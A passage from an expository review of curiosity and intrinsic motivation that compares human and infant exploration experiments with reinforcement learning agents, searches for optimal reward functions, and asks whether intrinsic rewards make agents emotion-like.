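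The researchers compare the random part to social media, where people scroll through new videos instead of doing something with a clearer reward. They liken these users to the 4-franc participants, who explored even though they knew the way to the best goal. The experiment involved no social media, and its participants saw the same 50 pictures again and again, whereas a feed can supply new videos indefinitely. Feeds also select videos that a user is likely to enjoy, so jokes, news and friends may keep people scrolling as much as novelty does.

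### Learning progress and a game nobody can learn

People explore for different reasons when they are choosing what to study than when they are looking for money. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested 382 adults online in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. On each of 250 turns, participants picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, guessed which of two foods a member of that family liked, and found out whether they were right.

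In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the food. In the next, a second feature varied but made no difference. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on two features together. In the last family, the computer chose the food at random each time, so there was nothing to learn.

The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and prepare for a test. These people chose the random family on 36.9% of turns, more than any other family. The remaining 186 could play however they liked, and they chose the random family on 23.4% of turns, slightly below the 25% expected from an even split. They chose the easiest family most often, on 33.0% of turns.

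Being told to learn therefore made people spend more time on noise. Nobody had told them that one family was impossible to learn, so they may have taken their poor results as a sign that they needed more practice. This differs from the attraction in the picture experiment because they were trying to master the random family, not just looking at something new.

Ten and colleagues modelled the value of each activity as:

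U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP

PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns on that activity. LP is learning progress, the difference in success between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The weights w₁ and w₂ vary from person to person. A model with both terms fitted 71% of those told to learn and 74% of the others better than a model with either term alone.

Following learning progress also seems to protect people from noise. The researchers compared people who mainly followed learning progress with people who mainly sought activities where they made many mistakes. Those who followed progress spent less time on the random family, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the other group.

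But not everyone follows learning progress. On a normalized scale, its average weight was 0.08 for people who played freely and 0.06 for those told to learn, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups, so many people must have had negative weights. Progress is also hard to measure over 15 turns. If someone guesses at random and we split the turns into seven and eight, the difference between the two success rates has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, so a lucky streak on the random family could easily look like learning.

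Learning progress and novelty can also guide exploration together. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that adults stayed with an activity longer when they were learning more from it. When they switched, they tended to choose activities that looked new and offered the progress they expected to make. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) reported a similar mixture in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, which studied 102 four-year-olds who guessed where cartoon characters were hiding.

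### Infants and medium surprise

Infants can't follow instructions, so researchers measure when they look away. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of boxes on a screen. Each box opened repeatedly to show either a toy or nothing, and the chance of a toy differed from box to box. The display ended when the infant looked away for more than a second.

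The researchers calculated the surprise of each event with the same rule the counting agent used in the switch and coin example. After ten toys in a row, for instance, an empty box has a surprise of 3.6 bits. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits, the surprise of an event with a 42% chance.

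The effect was small and only just statistically significant. It was larger in a second experiment, where 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy in each. Kidd and colleagues suggest that the effect could explain why infants sometimes prefer familiar things and sometimes new ones. If both choices are fairly predictable, the newer one is closer to the preferred level, but if both are very surprising, the more familiar one is closer.

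A preference for medium surprise would protect an infant from very complicated noise but not from simple noise. The TV with 50 pictures gives 5.6 bits of surprise, far more than the infants preferred. But a fair coin gives 1 bit on every toss, which is close to their favourite level, so this preference alone would give them little reason to stop watching it.

### Control in an alchemy game

Data from a video game give some support for empowerment. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. For example, fire and earth make lava. Players can find 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The game gives no explicit reward, yet the average player tried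 158 combinations.

The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of new elements it can help make, which is close to the original measure of empowerment. "Human" leads to 83, while "alien" leads only to "UFO". Players couldn't know this number for elements they hadn't made, so the researchers estimated it with neural networks trained on the meanings of words and other parts of the game.

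The players' choices fitted a mixture of empowerment (weight 0.38) and a preference for elements they had seldom used (weight 0.22). Players were more likely to continue after making an element with many uses. They were less likely to continue after simply making a new element, perhaps because people like to stop after a success.

The main difficulty is that a combination must work to be useful, so people who are only guessing what will work can look as if they want control. When the researchers compared only equally successful combinations, the weight for empowerment fell to 0.08. This was still clearly above zero, but much of the original effect probably came from people wanting the combination to work.

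They also built a simpler version of the game and a copy with scrambled pictures and meaningless names. In the version with meaningful names, 97 players preferred empowerment, with a weight of 0.30. In the scrambled version, the weight was −0.05 for 98 other players, and only the preference for rarely used elements remained. People seem to need some idea of what an object can do before they can seek control with it. Each combination always gives the same result, so the game can't show whether a preference for empowerment would keep people away from noise.

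### Do different tasks explain the disagreement?

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because each compared only a few possible signals.

| Experiment | What people did | Signals compared | What fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Looked for a goal | Novelty, surprise, uncertainty | Novelty |
| Modirshanechi and colleagues | Looked for a better goal, with random pictures nearby | Novelty, surprise, information gain, no intrinsic reward | Novelty |
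| Ten and colleagues | Chose what to practise | Success rate, learning progress | Both together |
| Brändle and colleagues | Combined elements | Empowerment, rarity of use | Both together, mainly empowerment |

The task probably matters. Novelty is a sensible guide for someone looking for a hidden goal, because the goal must be somewhere they haven't been. It helps less in choosing what to practise, because the activities soon become familiar and differ mainly in how much a person can learn from them. The 2023 review by Modirshanechi and colleagues suggests that people may have several intrinsic rewards at once and weight them differently in different tasks. It also notes that nobody has fitted one such model to many experiments, so this explanation could account for almost any result after the fact.

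Not every case of novelty seeking can be explained as a good strategy, either. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which people chose between a familiar option that paid half the time and a new one. In one setting, people had learned from experience that new options paid only 20% of the time, but they still chose the new one on more than 40% of trials. Choosing the new option cost them money even though the task was simple, with no path to search and no random pictures.

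No one seems to have directly replicated the 2025 experiment yet, but research from 2026 supports the view that people's exploration changes with the situation. *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off* found different patterns of exploration when people didn't have to give up rewards to explore. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 people drew cards to learn which of two decks contained more of a certain colour. They sometimes sought uncertainty and sometimes avoided it, whereas someone following a simple information-seeking rule would always seek it.

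*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared people and machines in Crafter, a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. The 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective. Adults who reached more milestones, such as making a pickaxe, also had higher scores for variety of situations, information gain and empowerment. Children who reached more milestones had higher scores for variety and empowerment but not for information gain, possibly because children tried many actions that did nothing.

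These correlations don't show what motivated the players. A player who makes a pickaxe, for whatever reason, can then do more things and reach more situations, which raises their empowerment and variety scores. Children who talked about their goals while playing also reached more milestones, but this analysis included only the ten children who spoke enough.

The adults explored further than any agent with an intrinsic reward, although each agent had a million steps of practice and the adults averaged about 2,700 actions. But the adults had a lifetime of experience with trees, tools and food, which the agents lacked. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have sought out meaningless variation, such as slight differences in where the trees stood. The researchers left such details out of their own measures because they assumed that people ignore them.

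### What stops curiosity?

Even when novelty attracts people, they eventually eat, sleep or do something else. Several processes can interrupt curiosity in people and other animals, and artificial agents have equivalents for only some of them.

| Brake | In people and other animals | Nearest equivalent in artificial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Interest in a particular thing fades | A novelty bonus that shrinks with each visit |
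| Satiety for one reward | A reward loses value after an animal has had enough, then recovers | A planned reduction in the bonus, usually without recovery |
| Hunger | A growing need competes with curiosity | Usually none |
| Fatigue | Attention and effort decline | A limit on steps or a cost for each one |
| Fear | Danger can outweigh interest | A penalty for harm, if the designer adds one |

Habituation is the closest match, but it offers little protection when every picture is new. Satiety could solve this problem if novelty as a whole lost its value for a while, as a food does after a meal. The 2-franc group showed no sign of tiring of novelty over four rounds, although the hope of more money may have kept them going. A better test would be to show people new pictures for an hour and then let them choose between more pictures and some other reward.

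Designers can make an agent's interest in all novelty fade. Meng and Cui describe Never Give Up (NGU), a method for Atari games that reduces intrinsic rewards during training. This shifts the agent from exploring to collecting points, but it isn't satiety, because the agent's interest in novelty doesn't return after a rest. Meng and Cui's own method reduces the reward for large prediction errors by taking a logarithm. An error ten times the recent average produces a reward of log(1 + 10), or about 2.4, instead of 10. This makes noise less attractive, but the reward never falls to zero while the errors continue.

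Animals sometimes explore despite hunger, but hunger grows until they act on it, and Warden's hungry rats worked harder for food than other rats did to explore. Most game-playing agents have no bodily needs. In Crafter, players lose health if they run out of food or water, but Lidayan and colleagues didn't reward their curious agents for eating. Food helped these agents only by keeping them alive to explore, and hunger didn't reduce their reward for novelty.

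In Kidd and colleagues' three-box experiment, the rate at which infants looked away rose by about 3% with each successive display, although every display had new boxes and toys. Over 32 displays, the rate grew to about two and a half times its starting level. The researchers attribute the change to tiredness, but a gradual loss of interest in novelty would produce the same pattern. They didn't find this effect in the one-box experiment.

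Effort can stop people from satisfying their curiosity without making them less curious. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* found that people were just as curious about an answer when they expected getting it to take more work. In the picture experiment, each extra click took little effort and cost no money, so the results may overestimate how long people would explore when exploring takes more effort or costs money.

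Fear restrains curiosity less than we might expect. The 2023 review by Modirshanechi and colleagues describes an experiment in which people risked a mild electric shock for a chance to learn the secret of a magic trick, though their preference for information weakened as the chance of a shock rose. An agent with only a novelty bonus has nothing like this fear, as the skull-jumping agent in Montezuma's Revenge showed. A designer can add a penalty for losing a life, but the agent usually has to lose some lives to learn what to avoid, whereas animals can fear certain dangers that have never hurt them.

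## Does it matter whether evolution or a designer chose the reward?

A learning procedure works the same way whether evolution or a designer chose its reward. A program given a copy of a rat's reward function would learn from it as it would from any other. The origin still matters because it determines which situations the reward has had to work in. Natural selection favours rewards that help animals over whole lifetimes in varied surroundings, while a designer usually tunes a bonus on a few tasks.

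*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nature does not provide organisms with a reward function, so evolution must have produced the preferences they start with. Researchers have imitated this process by trying many rewards and keeping those whose learners perform best. The selected rewards often lead to curiosity, but they can fail badly when the environment contains something that was not included in the search.

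### Choosing a reward by its results

The best-known version of this search is the optimal reward framework, which Singh and colleagues set out in their 2010 paper. It needs a learner, a set of possible reward functions, a range of environments and a measure of fitness, such as the number of meals eaten. The search then has five steps:

1. Pick a reward function r.
2. Put the learner in a randomly chosen environment and let it learn from r for a whole lifetime.
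3. Score the lifetime by its fitness, regardless of how much reward the learner collected.
4. Repeat in other environments and average the scores.
5. Keep the reward function with the highest average.

In symbols, the optimal reward function is:

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime spent learning from r, F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, and E is the average over environments and lifetimes. "Arg max" means the r that makes this average largest.

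The search across lifetimes can build in only what the environments have in common, such as the fact that food comes in boxes. The learner has to find out the rest, such as where the boxes are. Rolls describes much the same division between genes and learning.

The possible rewards include one based on fitness alone, such as a point for each meal, so the optimal reward can't do worse than that one. It can do better if the learner has limitations. Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best to care only about its number of descendants. An agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as eating and sex.

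### The boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the framework with a simulated animal on a 6 × 6 grid. Barriers with gaps divided the grid into four rooms, and two of its corners each held a box. The boxes' locations varied between lifetimes but not within them.

The agent could move, open a box or eat. Opening a box left it half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat on the next step, before the prey escaped. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step, which put food back inside. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness and satisfied its hunger for one step.

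The reward could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions of this kind. In the harder version of the experiment, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. No agent could gain fitness during those first steps, so a good reward had to make the agent do something during them that would help later.

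The best reward function gave 0.5 when the agent had just eaten and both boxes were open, and 0.3 when only one was open. It penalized hunger less when a box was half-open, so opening a box, even an empty one, was a hungry agent's best option. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, so it already knew the route when food appeared.

In the second half, the agent ate from both boxes in turn. An open box took ten steps to close on average, and walking to the other box usually took fewer. Agents whose reward depended only on eating mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

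Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time than agents with the best one, but they gained less fitness because they didn't stop long enough to eat.

The experiment shows that selection for eating can produce a reward for something other than eating. It is weaker evidence about how animals came to like handling objects, because the researchers made such a reward easy to find. They let the reward depend on the state of the boxes and chose how often the boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile.

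### A reward for places not visited lately

A second experiment produced something closer to curiosity. The agent moved through three dead-end corridors on a 3 × 3 grid, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, out of sight until the agent went there. The agent planned with a model that would have been accurate only if the agent could see everything relevant, so it kept expecting food where it had eaten before.

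The reward was a weighted sum of two terms, one for having just eaten and one for taking an action that the agent had not taken recently in the same place. With the eating term alone, the agent got stuck in most environments and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The best reward gave a relatively large weight to actions not taken recently. Agents with this reward searched the corridors systematically and ate several orders of magnitude more worms than agents rewarded only for eating.

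A better planner wouldn't have needed the extra term, because it could have remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations. A reward suited to one learner may therefore be wrong for another, even in the same world.

The experiments also support the continuum that Barto described, in which intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly they serve fitness. In the boxes experiment, the same search produced the reward for eating and the reward for opening boxes. The learning procedure did not distinguish between them, and only someone who knew how the researchers measured fitness could tell which served it more directly.

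### Searching for curiosity on a larger scale

Trying every reward function is practical only in tiny worlds. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) instead searched a space of short programs. Each program computed an intrinsic reward using up to seven operations, such as training a neural network or comparing two lists of numbers. After removing duplicates and obvious failures, the researchers had about 52,000 programs, and they tested half of them in a simple grid world.

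The best program had only five operations. It trained a network to predict the agent's action from the state, and gave the agent a reward when the prediction changed sharply from one state to the next. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of this idea, which the researchers believed was new.

The programs also worked on quite different tasks. With a simulated four-legged walking robot, the best 16 averaged about 68 to 80 points, compared with 67 to 99 for three published methods and −95 to −40 for simple baselines such as random rewards. This is good evidence that a curiosity reward chosen in one environment can be useful in others.

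It doesn't show that curiosity emerges from selection for something else, because the score in the grid world was the number of different squares the agent visited. The researchers had in effect selected for exploration directly. They did select for task performance in another part of the study, where they searched for the best way to combine the intrinsic reward i with the task reward r. The winning formula for an agent at step t of a lifetime of T steps was:

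reward = [(1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r] / (1 + i)

If the intrinsic reward i is 0.1 and the external reward r is 1, the combined reward is 0.1 at the start of life, all of it intrinsic. It rises to about 0.51 halfway through and 0.92 at the end, when only 0.01 comes from curiosity. The search found a way to fade out the bonus, as designers usually do, though only in a simple game of landing a spacecraft.

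In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to generate an agent's reward. The network's input was the agent's entire history so far. After each stretch of learning, the researchers adjusted the network to increase the task reward the agent would collect over its lifetime. Each new agent started with a random policy, so it inherited only the reward.

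In one world, a hidden goal stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 attempts but moved between lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, then stopped rewarding exploration, because each lifetime had only one goal. Agents given bonuses based on visit counts or prediction errors kept exploring after they found it. People can behave more like these agents. In the experiment with 50 random pictures, some participants kept exploring although they already knew the way to the most valuable goal.

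In another world, two objects swapped their values every 250 attempts. A few attempts before each swap, the learned reward began to penalize the agent's favourite choice. The agent then varied its behaviour more and adapted quickly to the change. Curiosity in these experiments responded to what was uncertain in a particular kind of world.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) presented an earlier method that also learned a reward that varied with the situation, but Zheng and colleagues point out that it considered only one lifetime and one attempt at a time. Such a reward can't encourage an agent to make a poor attempt now to do better on the next one.

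Zheng and colleagues also tested Rolls's reason for building in goals instead of actions by reversing the agent's controls, so that left became right and up became down. The learned reward still trained new agents well, because it depended on where an agent went and not on which control it used. They also tried two methods that carry over policies from earlier lives. With the controls unchanged, one did better than the learned reward and the other did worse, but both did poorly with the controls reversed. An agent that inherits a goal must spend time learning how to reach it, but the goal still works if the agent's body changes.

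### What recent searches found and missed

Two studies from 2026 give more mixed results. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) searched for the best order in which to emphasize three rewards during training. One was given whenever the agent changed its position, its direction or what it was carrying, another was a standard novelty bonus, and the third was for being close to the goal. The rewards represent a proposed sequence in human development, in which babies discover that their movements have effects, infants are then attracted to new things, and adolescents later seek rewards.

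The search consistently put novelty first instead. This is weak evidence against the human sequence, since almost any successful move in a grid world earns the reward for having an effect, while a baby has to learn to control its limbs. The benefit was also uneven. On a task with a key and a door, the best schedule scored 0.744, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone. On a second task, one search method's schedule scored 0.902, compared with 0.871 for the task reward alone, but two other methods' schedules scored 0.266 and failed completely in seven of ten runs. The search scored each schedule on a single training run, so it could easily select one that had done well by chance.

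Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for a set of drives more like hunger. The agent had four needs, which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, putting something down, or opening or closing a door or box. The total drive and the reward were:

V = Σ w × h²

reward = V before the step − V after it

Each need h ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5, and w was its weight. In the winning reward function, the need to pick things up had a weight of 0.632, and one pickup reduced the need to zero, so the first pickup gave a reward of 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16. Only the need for new views grew back, so later pickups gave no reward.

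Metoyer trained agents with the searched reward on a task that the search had not used. They succeeded in 45.7% of attempts, averaged over training, compared with 6.4% for agents with a novelty bonus and 0.4% for agents with the task reward alone. A reward that Metoyer designed by hand reached 76.8%, but on this task it included specific bonuses for finding the key and opening the locked door. The searched reward did better than the hand-designed one on another task, where neither included such bonuses.

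Metoyer then added a free action that set all four needs to zero. Taking it at the start of an attempt gave a reward of about 0.64, equal to the entire starting drive. When Metoyer retrained agents on a task from the search, their average success fell from 82.9% to 13.6%. Agents with no intrinsic reward had reached 28.6% in separate runs of the same task.

Late in training, the agents pressed the button on only 7.9% of steps, less than the one in seven expected from random choice. The button probably did harm by using up the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which normally guided agents toward the goal. The search had not selected against this shortcut because no agent had ever had the button during the search. Animals respond to artificial sweeteners for a similar reason, as their ancestors had little need to distinguish sweetness from energy.

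### When each reward helps

The best intrinsic reward also depends on what the agent will need later. Gruaz and colleagues tested this in their simulated worlds by adding an external reward in one of three ways. They compared six intrinsic rewards in 135 types of world, which differed in layout and room size.

| When the external reward appeared | Best single intrinsic reward | What the agent needed |
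|---|---|---|
| From the start, in an unknown place | Information gain | To discover places quickly |
| After 2,000 steps, in a place the agent was told about | Information gain | An accurate map |
| After 2,000 steps, without any announcement | Novelty | To keep visiting every place |

Novelty helped in the last case because novelty seekers spread their visits evenly, so they don't leave any place unchecked for long. An agent rewarded only for information gain has no preference between actions once it has learned its way around, so it wanders at random.

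Rearranging a world from a single line of states into a branching tree changed novelty from one of the best rewards for discovering states to one of the worst. Novelty-seeking agents sometimes preferred a route to a rarely visited place over an action they had never tried, and so missed whole branches. They also built less accurate maps of worlds with one large hub, because learning where all its exits led meant returning to the hub many times after it had become familiar.

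*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) also found that information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty. It proposes combining information gain with empowerment, because an agent needs an accurate model of its world to know where it has control. In Gruaz and colleagues' simulations, a reward of three parts information gain to one part novelty came close to the best result for all three kinds of external reward.

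These results make it risky to infer from one kind of world what evolution should have favoured. Gruaz and colleagues note that the earlier experiment, in which people searched for a goal picture, used a world with almost no branches, which favours novelty. They suggest repeating it in a branching world. They set the agents' randomness separately for each reward and type of world, whereas an animal has to use much the same brain everywhere.

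### Curiosity's place among other goals

Rolls treats novelty as one gene-specified goal among many. It competes with food, warmth and company, and an animal can want something new for its own sake. This explains why curiosity can persist when it brings no food, but it doesn't explain how strong curiosity should be, which Rolls leaves to natural selection.

On a rival view, curiosity is a means to later reward. Suppose a familiar box always contains half a biscuit. A new box either always contains a whole biscuit, with a probability of 30%, or is always empty. With one visit left, the familiar box is better, because the new one yields 0.3 biscuits on average. With ten visits left, a child who tries the new box once and then sticks with the better one can expect 0.3 + 9 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 6.15 biscuits. That is 1.15 more than the 5 biscuits from visiting only the familiar box.

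If this view is right, curiosity should fall as the time left to use information runs out, and disappear when information is useless. The reward that Zheng and colleagues' network learned roughly followed this pattern, but the monkeys that chose to learn early about water they would get anyway did not, and neither did people who kept choosing new options that were usually less rewarding. This makes it doubtful that animals work out the value of information each time.

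The view is more convincing as an account of evolution. Alet and colleagues propose that evolution produced curiosity because exploring early in life leads to more reward later. If so, information was useful on average to an animal's ancestors, and the animal now finds novelty rewarding in itself. This is compatible with Rolls's theory because it explains why novelty became a goal.

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review, reverses the order and makes intrinsic motivation the single objective that all other goals serve. On this view, thirst is a temporary drive that keeps an animal able to explore, and choosing a particular well is a temporary goal that serves the drive. The review's main example is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep its future actions and situations as varied as possible. At each step it earns:

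H(action | state) + k × H(next state | state, action)

H is entropy, and k sets how much varied results count compared with varied actions. If we count only the actions, an animal choosing among four with equal probability earns 2 bits per step, and a dead one earns nothing. Suppose the animal has energy for ten more steps. If it wanders until it dies, it earns 20 bits. If it goes straight to food three steps away, it earns nothing on the way, but the meal might give it 20 more steps, which would earn it 40 bits. An agent can therefore seek food without any reward for eating.

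The review argues that a single objective prevents an infinite regress, in which every goal needs a higher goal to decide when to pursue it. It also argues that maximizing a fixed extrinsic reward would lead to repetitive behaviour, whereas animals keep exploring even when they have enough food. It cites rats that explored mazes instead of staying in a cage with free food.

These arguments work better against a single fixed reward than against Rolls's theory. If the value of each food falls as an animal eats it, and other needs keep growing, many goals can produce varied behaviour without a higher goal to choose between them. The rats' behaviour shows that exploration can take priority over food, but it doesn't show that they eat in order to explore. Singh and colleagues mention that animals eagerly eat food with no apparent benefit to their bodies, which is easier to explain if taste is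 rewarding in itself. A defender could reply that evolution built in such tastes as shortcuts to the main objective, but then the theory would predict much the same behaviour as Rolls's.

The maximum occupancy principle also has a version of the noisy-TV problem. The review acknowledges that an agent following the principle could stay forever at a roulette table with a vast number of possible bets. In Gruaz and colleagues' simulations, agents following a version of the principle were worse at finding new states and learning how the world worked than agents seeking novelty, surprise or information gain. But the principle is meant to produce varied behaviour, so this result counts against it only as an explanation of curiosity.

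In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) doubts that any single ultimate objective, including reproductive fitness, can account for all intelligence. He proposes that agents choose their own goals by expected prediction error, which is the value an agent could get by pursuing a goal minus the value it currently expects. If a goal is worth 0.8 and the agent expects 0.3, the expected prediction error is 0.5. Once the agent expects 0.8, the error is zero and the agent moves on to another goal.

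An agent that is free to choose its own goals is at risk of rewarding itself for whatever it already does. Gershman observes that natural selection limits this in animals, because an animal that enjoys something harmful, such as falling off cliffs, won't live long. A program has no such limit unless its designer builds one in.

### How the two origins differ in practice

Natural selection tests a reward on large numbers of animals, so one animal's luck has little effect. Designers can run far fewer tests. The best reward in Metoyer's main search scored 0.707 on three training runs per task, but only 0.587 on ten new ones. Tuning on a single game has a similar weakness. Bonuses tuned on Montezuma's Revenge did no better than simple random exploration on most other hard games.

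Designers do have the advantage of foresight. Natural selection can't prepare animals for a danger that none of their ancestors met, whereas a designer can add a suspected shortcut to the tests before choosing a reward. Metoyer recommends doing this, although it helps only with shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

Evolved drives usually last for life, although their strength varies, while designers often fade out a bonus. Some bonuses, called shaping rewards, are built to fade. They speed up learning without changing which policy is best, and they act like different initial value estimates, which experience then corrects. Singh and colleagues note that a shaping reward for opening boxes would have helped in their experiment only if it had lasted through the 10,000 steps without food.

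A drive that fades makes sense when the task is fixed and training will end. A lasting drive is better when the world may change without warning, as in Gruaz and colleagues' test with an unannounced reward. Zheng and colleagues' network learned to end exploration in a world with one fixed goal and to revive it in a world where values changed. So whether a drive should last depends more on the environment than on whether evolution or a designer chose the reward.

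Animals also switch among many goals, whereas a typical agent adds its rewards together with fixed weights. An agent that sums its rewards can still switch among goals if the terms in the sum change with its needs. In Metoyer's formula, fully relieving a need gives a reward of w if the need has grown to 1 but only a quarter of that if it is at 0.5, so a neglected need becomes more attractive relative to the others as it grows. The novelty bonus in most game-playing agents doesn't depend on a growing need in this way.

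## Do intrinsic rewards make an artificial agent more emotion-like?

Intrinsic rewards make an artificial agent a little more emotion-like, mostly during training. They give it something to seek besides the designer's task, and they produce signals that rise and fall roughly as interest does. But the best-known curious agents probably act from what Rolls would call habit, and a novelty bonus is no reason to think that an agent feels anything.

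### Interest and frustration in a program

Rolls proposes that an emotion is a state that results when a reward arrives or fails to arrive. If he is right, an agent that learns from a novelty bonus should have counterparts of several emotions. The table extends his scheme to interest and boredom.

| Event | Emotion in an animal | Counterpart in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Something new appears | Pleasure or interest | A large bonus |
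| Expected novelty is missing, but the animal can look elsewhere | Frustration | A smaller bonus than the agent predicted |
| Expected novelty is missing, and the animal can do nothing about it | Sadness | A smaller bonus than the agent predicted |
| Nothing is new any more | Boredom | A bonus near zero, as the agent predicted |

An agent that learns only from game points already has rewards that may or may not arrive, and a novelty bonus adds another kind. In games where points are rare, the bonus does make rewards more frequent, so the agent has more to gain or miss.

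An artificial agent's response is less like emotion when an expected reward is missing. Frustration can make an animal work harder, but a typical reinforcement learning agent gets the same low reward whether or not it can do anything about the loss, and it becomes less likely to repeat the action it just took.

### Joy as a prediction error

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, ties emotion to a different quantity. This is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse a situation has become than the agent expected:

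δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the agent's estimate of the value of its previous state, r is the reward it just received, V(s′) is the estimated value of the new state, and γ is the discount factor. Broekens proposes that joy is a positive error and distress a negative one.

Suppose an agent stands in a doorway whose value it estimates at 0.8. It enters a new room, receives a bonus of 1 and estimates the room's value at 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.45 − 0.8, or 0.65, which Broekens would call joy. After several visits, the bonus and the room's estimated value have both fallen to 0.2. If the agent still values the doorway at 0.8, the error is 0.2 + 0.18 − 0.8, or −0.42, which counts as distress. Once the doorway's estimated value has fallen to 0.38, the error is zero.

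*Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014) gives a reason for choosing the temporal difference error over the reward. People enjoy a repeated reward less each time, and they enjoy an expected present less than an unexpected one. In a standard learning program, the reward stays the same however often it comes, but the error shrinks as the agent learns to predict the reward.

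This argument is less persuasive for curious agents, because a novelty bonus also shrinks with repetition. The agent's estimates are based on earlier visits, when the bonus was larger, so each new visit tends to bring slightly less reward than expected until the estimates catch up. On Broekens's theory, the agent would go through mild distress before settling at zero, which is a fair match for growing bored with a place.

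Schmidhuber equates fun with learning progress, which is the intrinsic reward itself. An agent that learns to compress its data by another 5 bits every hour, exactly as it expects to, would have fun in his sense but no joy in Broekens's, which requires an outcome better than expected.

Broekens treats hope and fear as joy and distress about imagined events. He gives the example of his six-year-old son, who was safer beside a ravine with his mother holding him tightly than he had been playing on some rocks. His mother was afraid at the ravine because she could imagine him falling. If fear requires imagination, an agent trained with random network distillation (RND) can't have it, because the agent has no model of what its actions will lead to. *Optimistic Risk Perception* instead identifies hope and fear with the estimated value of a state, which an RND agent does have.

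Rolls holds that dopamine neurons use the prediction error to train habits, which involve little emotion. In his account, the emotional response to a missing reward depends on the orbitofrontal cortex, where some neurons respond when an expected reward doesn't come. Monkeys can then switch to another choice after a single failure. So the signal that trains a curious agent would be an emotion on Broekens's theory, but Rolls would consider it part of habit learning.

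### Novelty and control as appraisals

Many researchers have deliberately built emotions into learning agents. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* reviews 52 papers on such agents. In an early example from 1998, Gadanho and Hallam gave a robot internal variables for hunger, pain, temperature and restlessness. Restlessness rose when the robot made no progress, and a high level produced "anger". Collisions produced "fear", but less of it when the robot was hungry or restless. A novelty bonus does not interact with other needs in this way.

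Other designers start from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from evaluating an event's relevance to oneself. People may appraise an event as new, for instance, or as within their control. The survey points out that these appraisals overlap heavily with intrinsic rewards. One paper measures how long ago an agent was last in a state:

recency = 1 − 1/c

If c is the number of steps since the last visit, the result is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.9 after ten. An emotion researcher can treat this value as an appraisal, and an engineer can add it to the reward. The survey also lists the information-gain reward from *VIME* as a measure of "curiosity/surprise".

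Shared formulas make it easy to borrow ideas between the two fields, but also to overstate what a program has. Calling a variable "control" doesn't give an agent a sense of control, and designers in the survey used the word for quite different things. In one agent, control was high in states it had visited often, in another it was high when there were no obstacles, and in a third it depended on the ratio of successes to failures.

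Appraisals, such as those of novelty and control, are only parts of emotions. Several of the surveyed agents compute these two without deriving any emotion from them. Broekens argues that noticing something new can contribute to an emotion but isn't enough for one, because surprise is neither good nor bad in itself. A curiosity bonus, however, makes surprise count as good.

*Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2025) derives a utility function from assumptions about how a mind might form concepts, and uses it to explain humour, psychopathy and advertising. The framework is theoretical, so it shows how emotion could fit into reinforcement learning, but not that any agent has it. *Grounding Insight* (2026) proposes an artificial affect signal for explaining learning agents to people. Such a signal can help explain an agent even if it has no effect on the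 agent, as when a robot's light turns green after a positive prediction error.

### Four conditions for emotion

Rolls's theory requires more than a reward signal for emotion. The reward must be a goal that an animal can pursue with arbitrary actions, and it must produce a state that comes between the stimulus and the action. Different rewards must produce different states, and the goal must still be controlling the behaviour. An RND agent playing Montezuma's Revenge meets some of these conditions better than others. The judgements below are inferences from how the program works, not experimental results.

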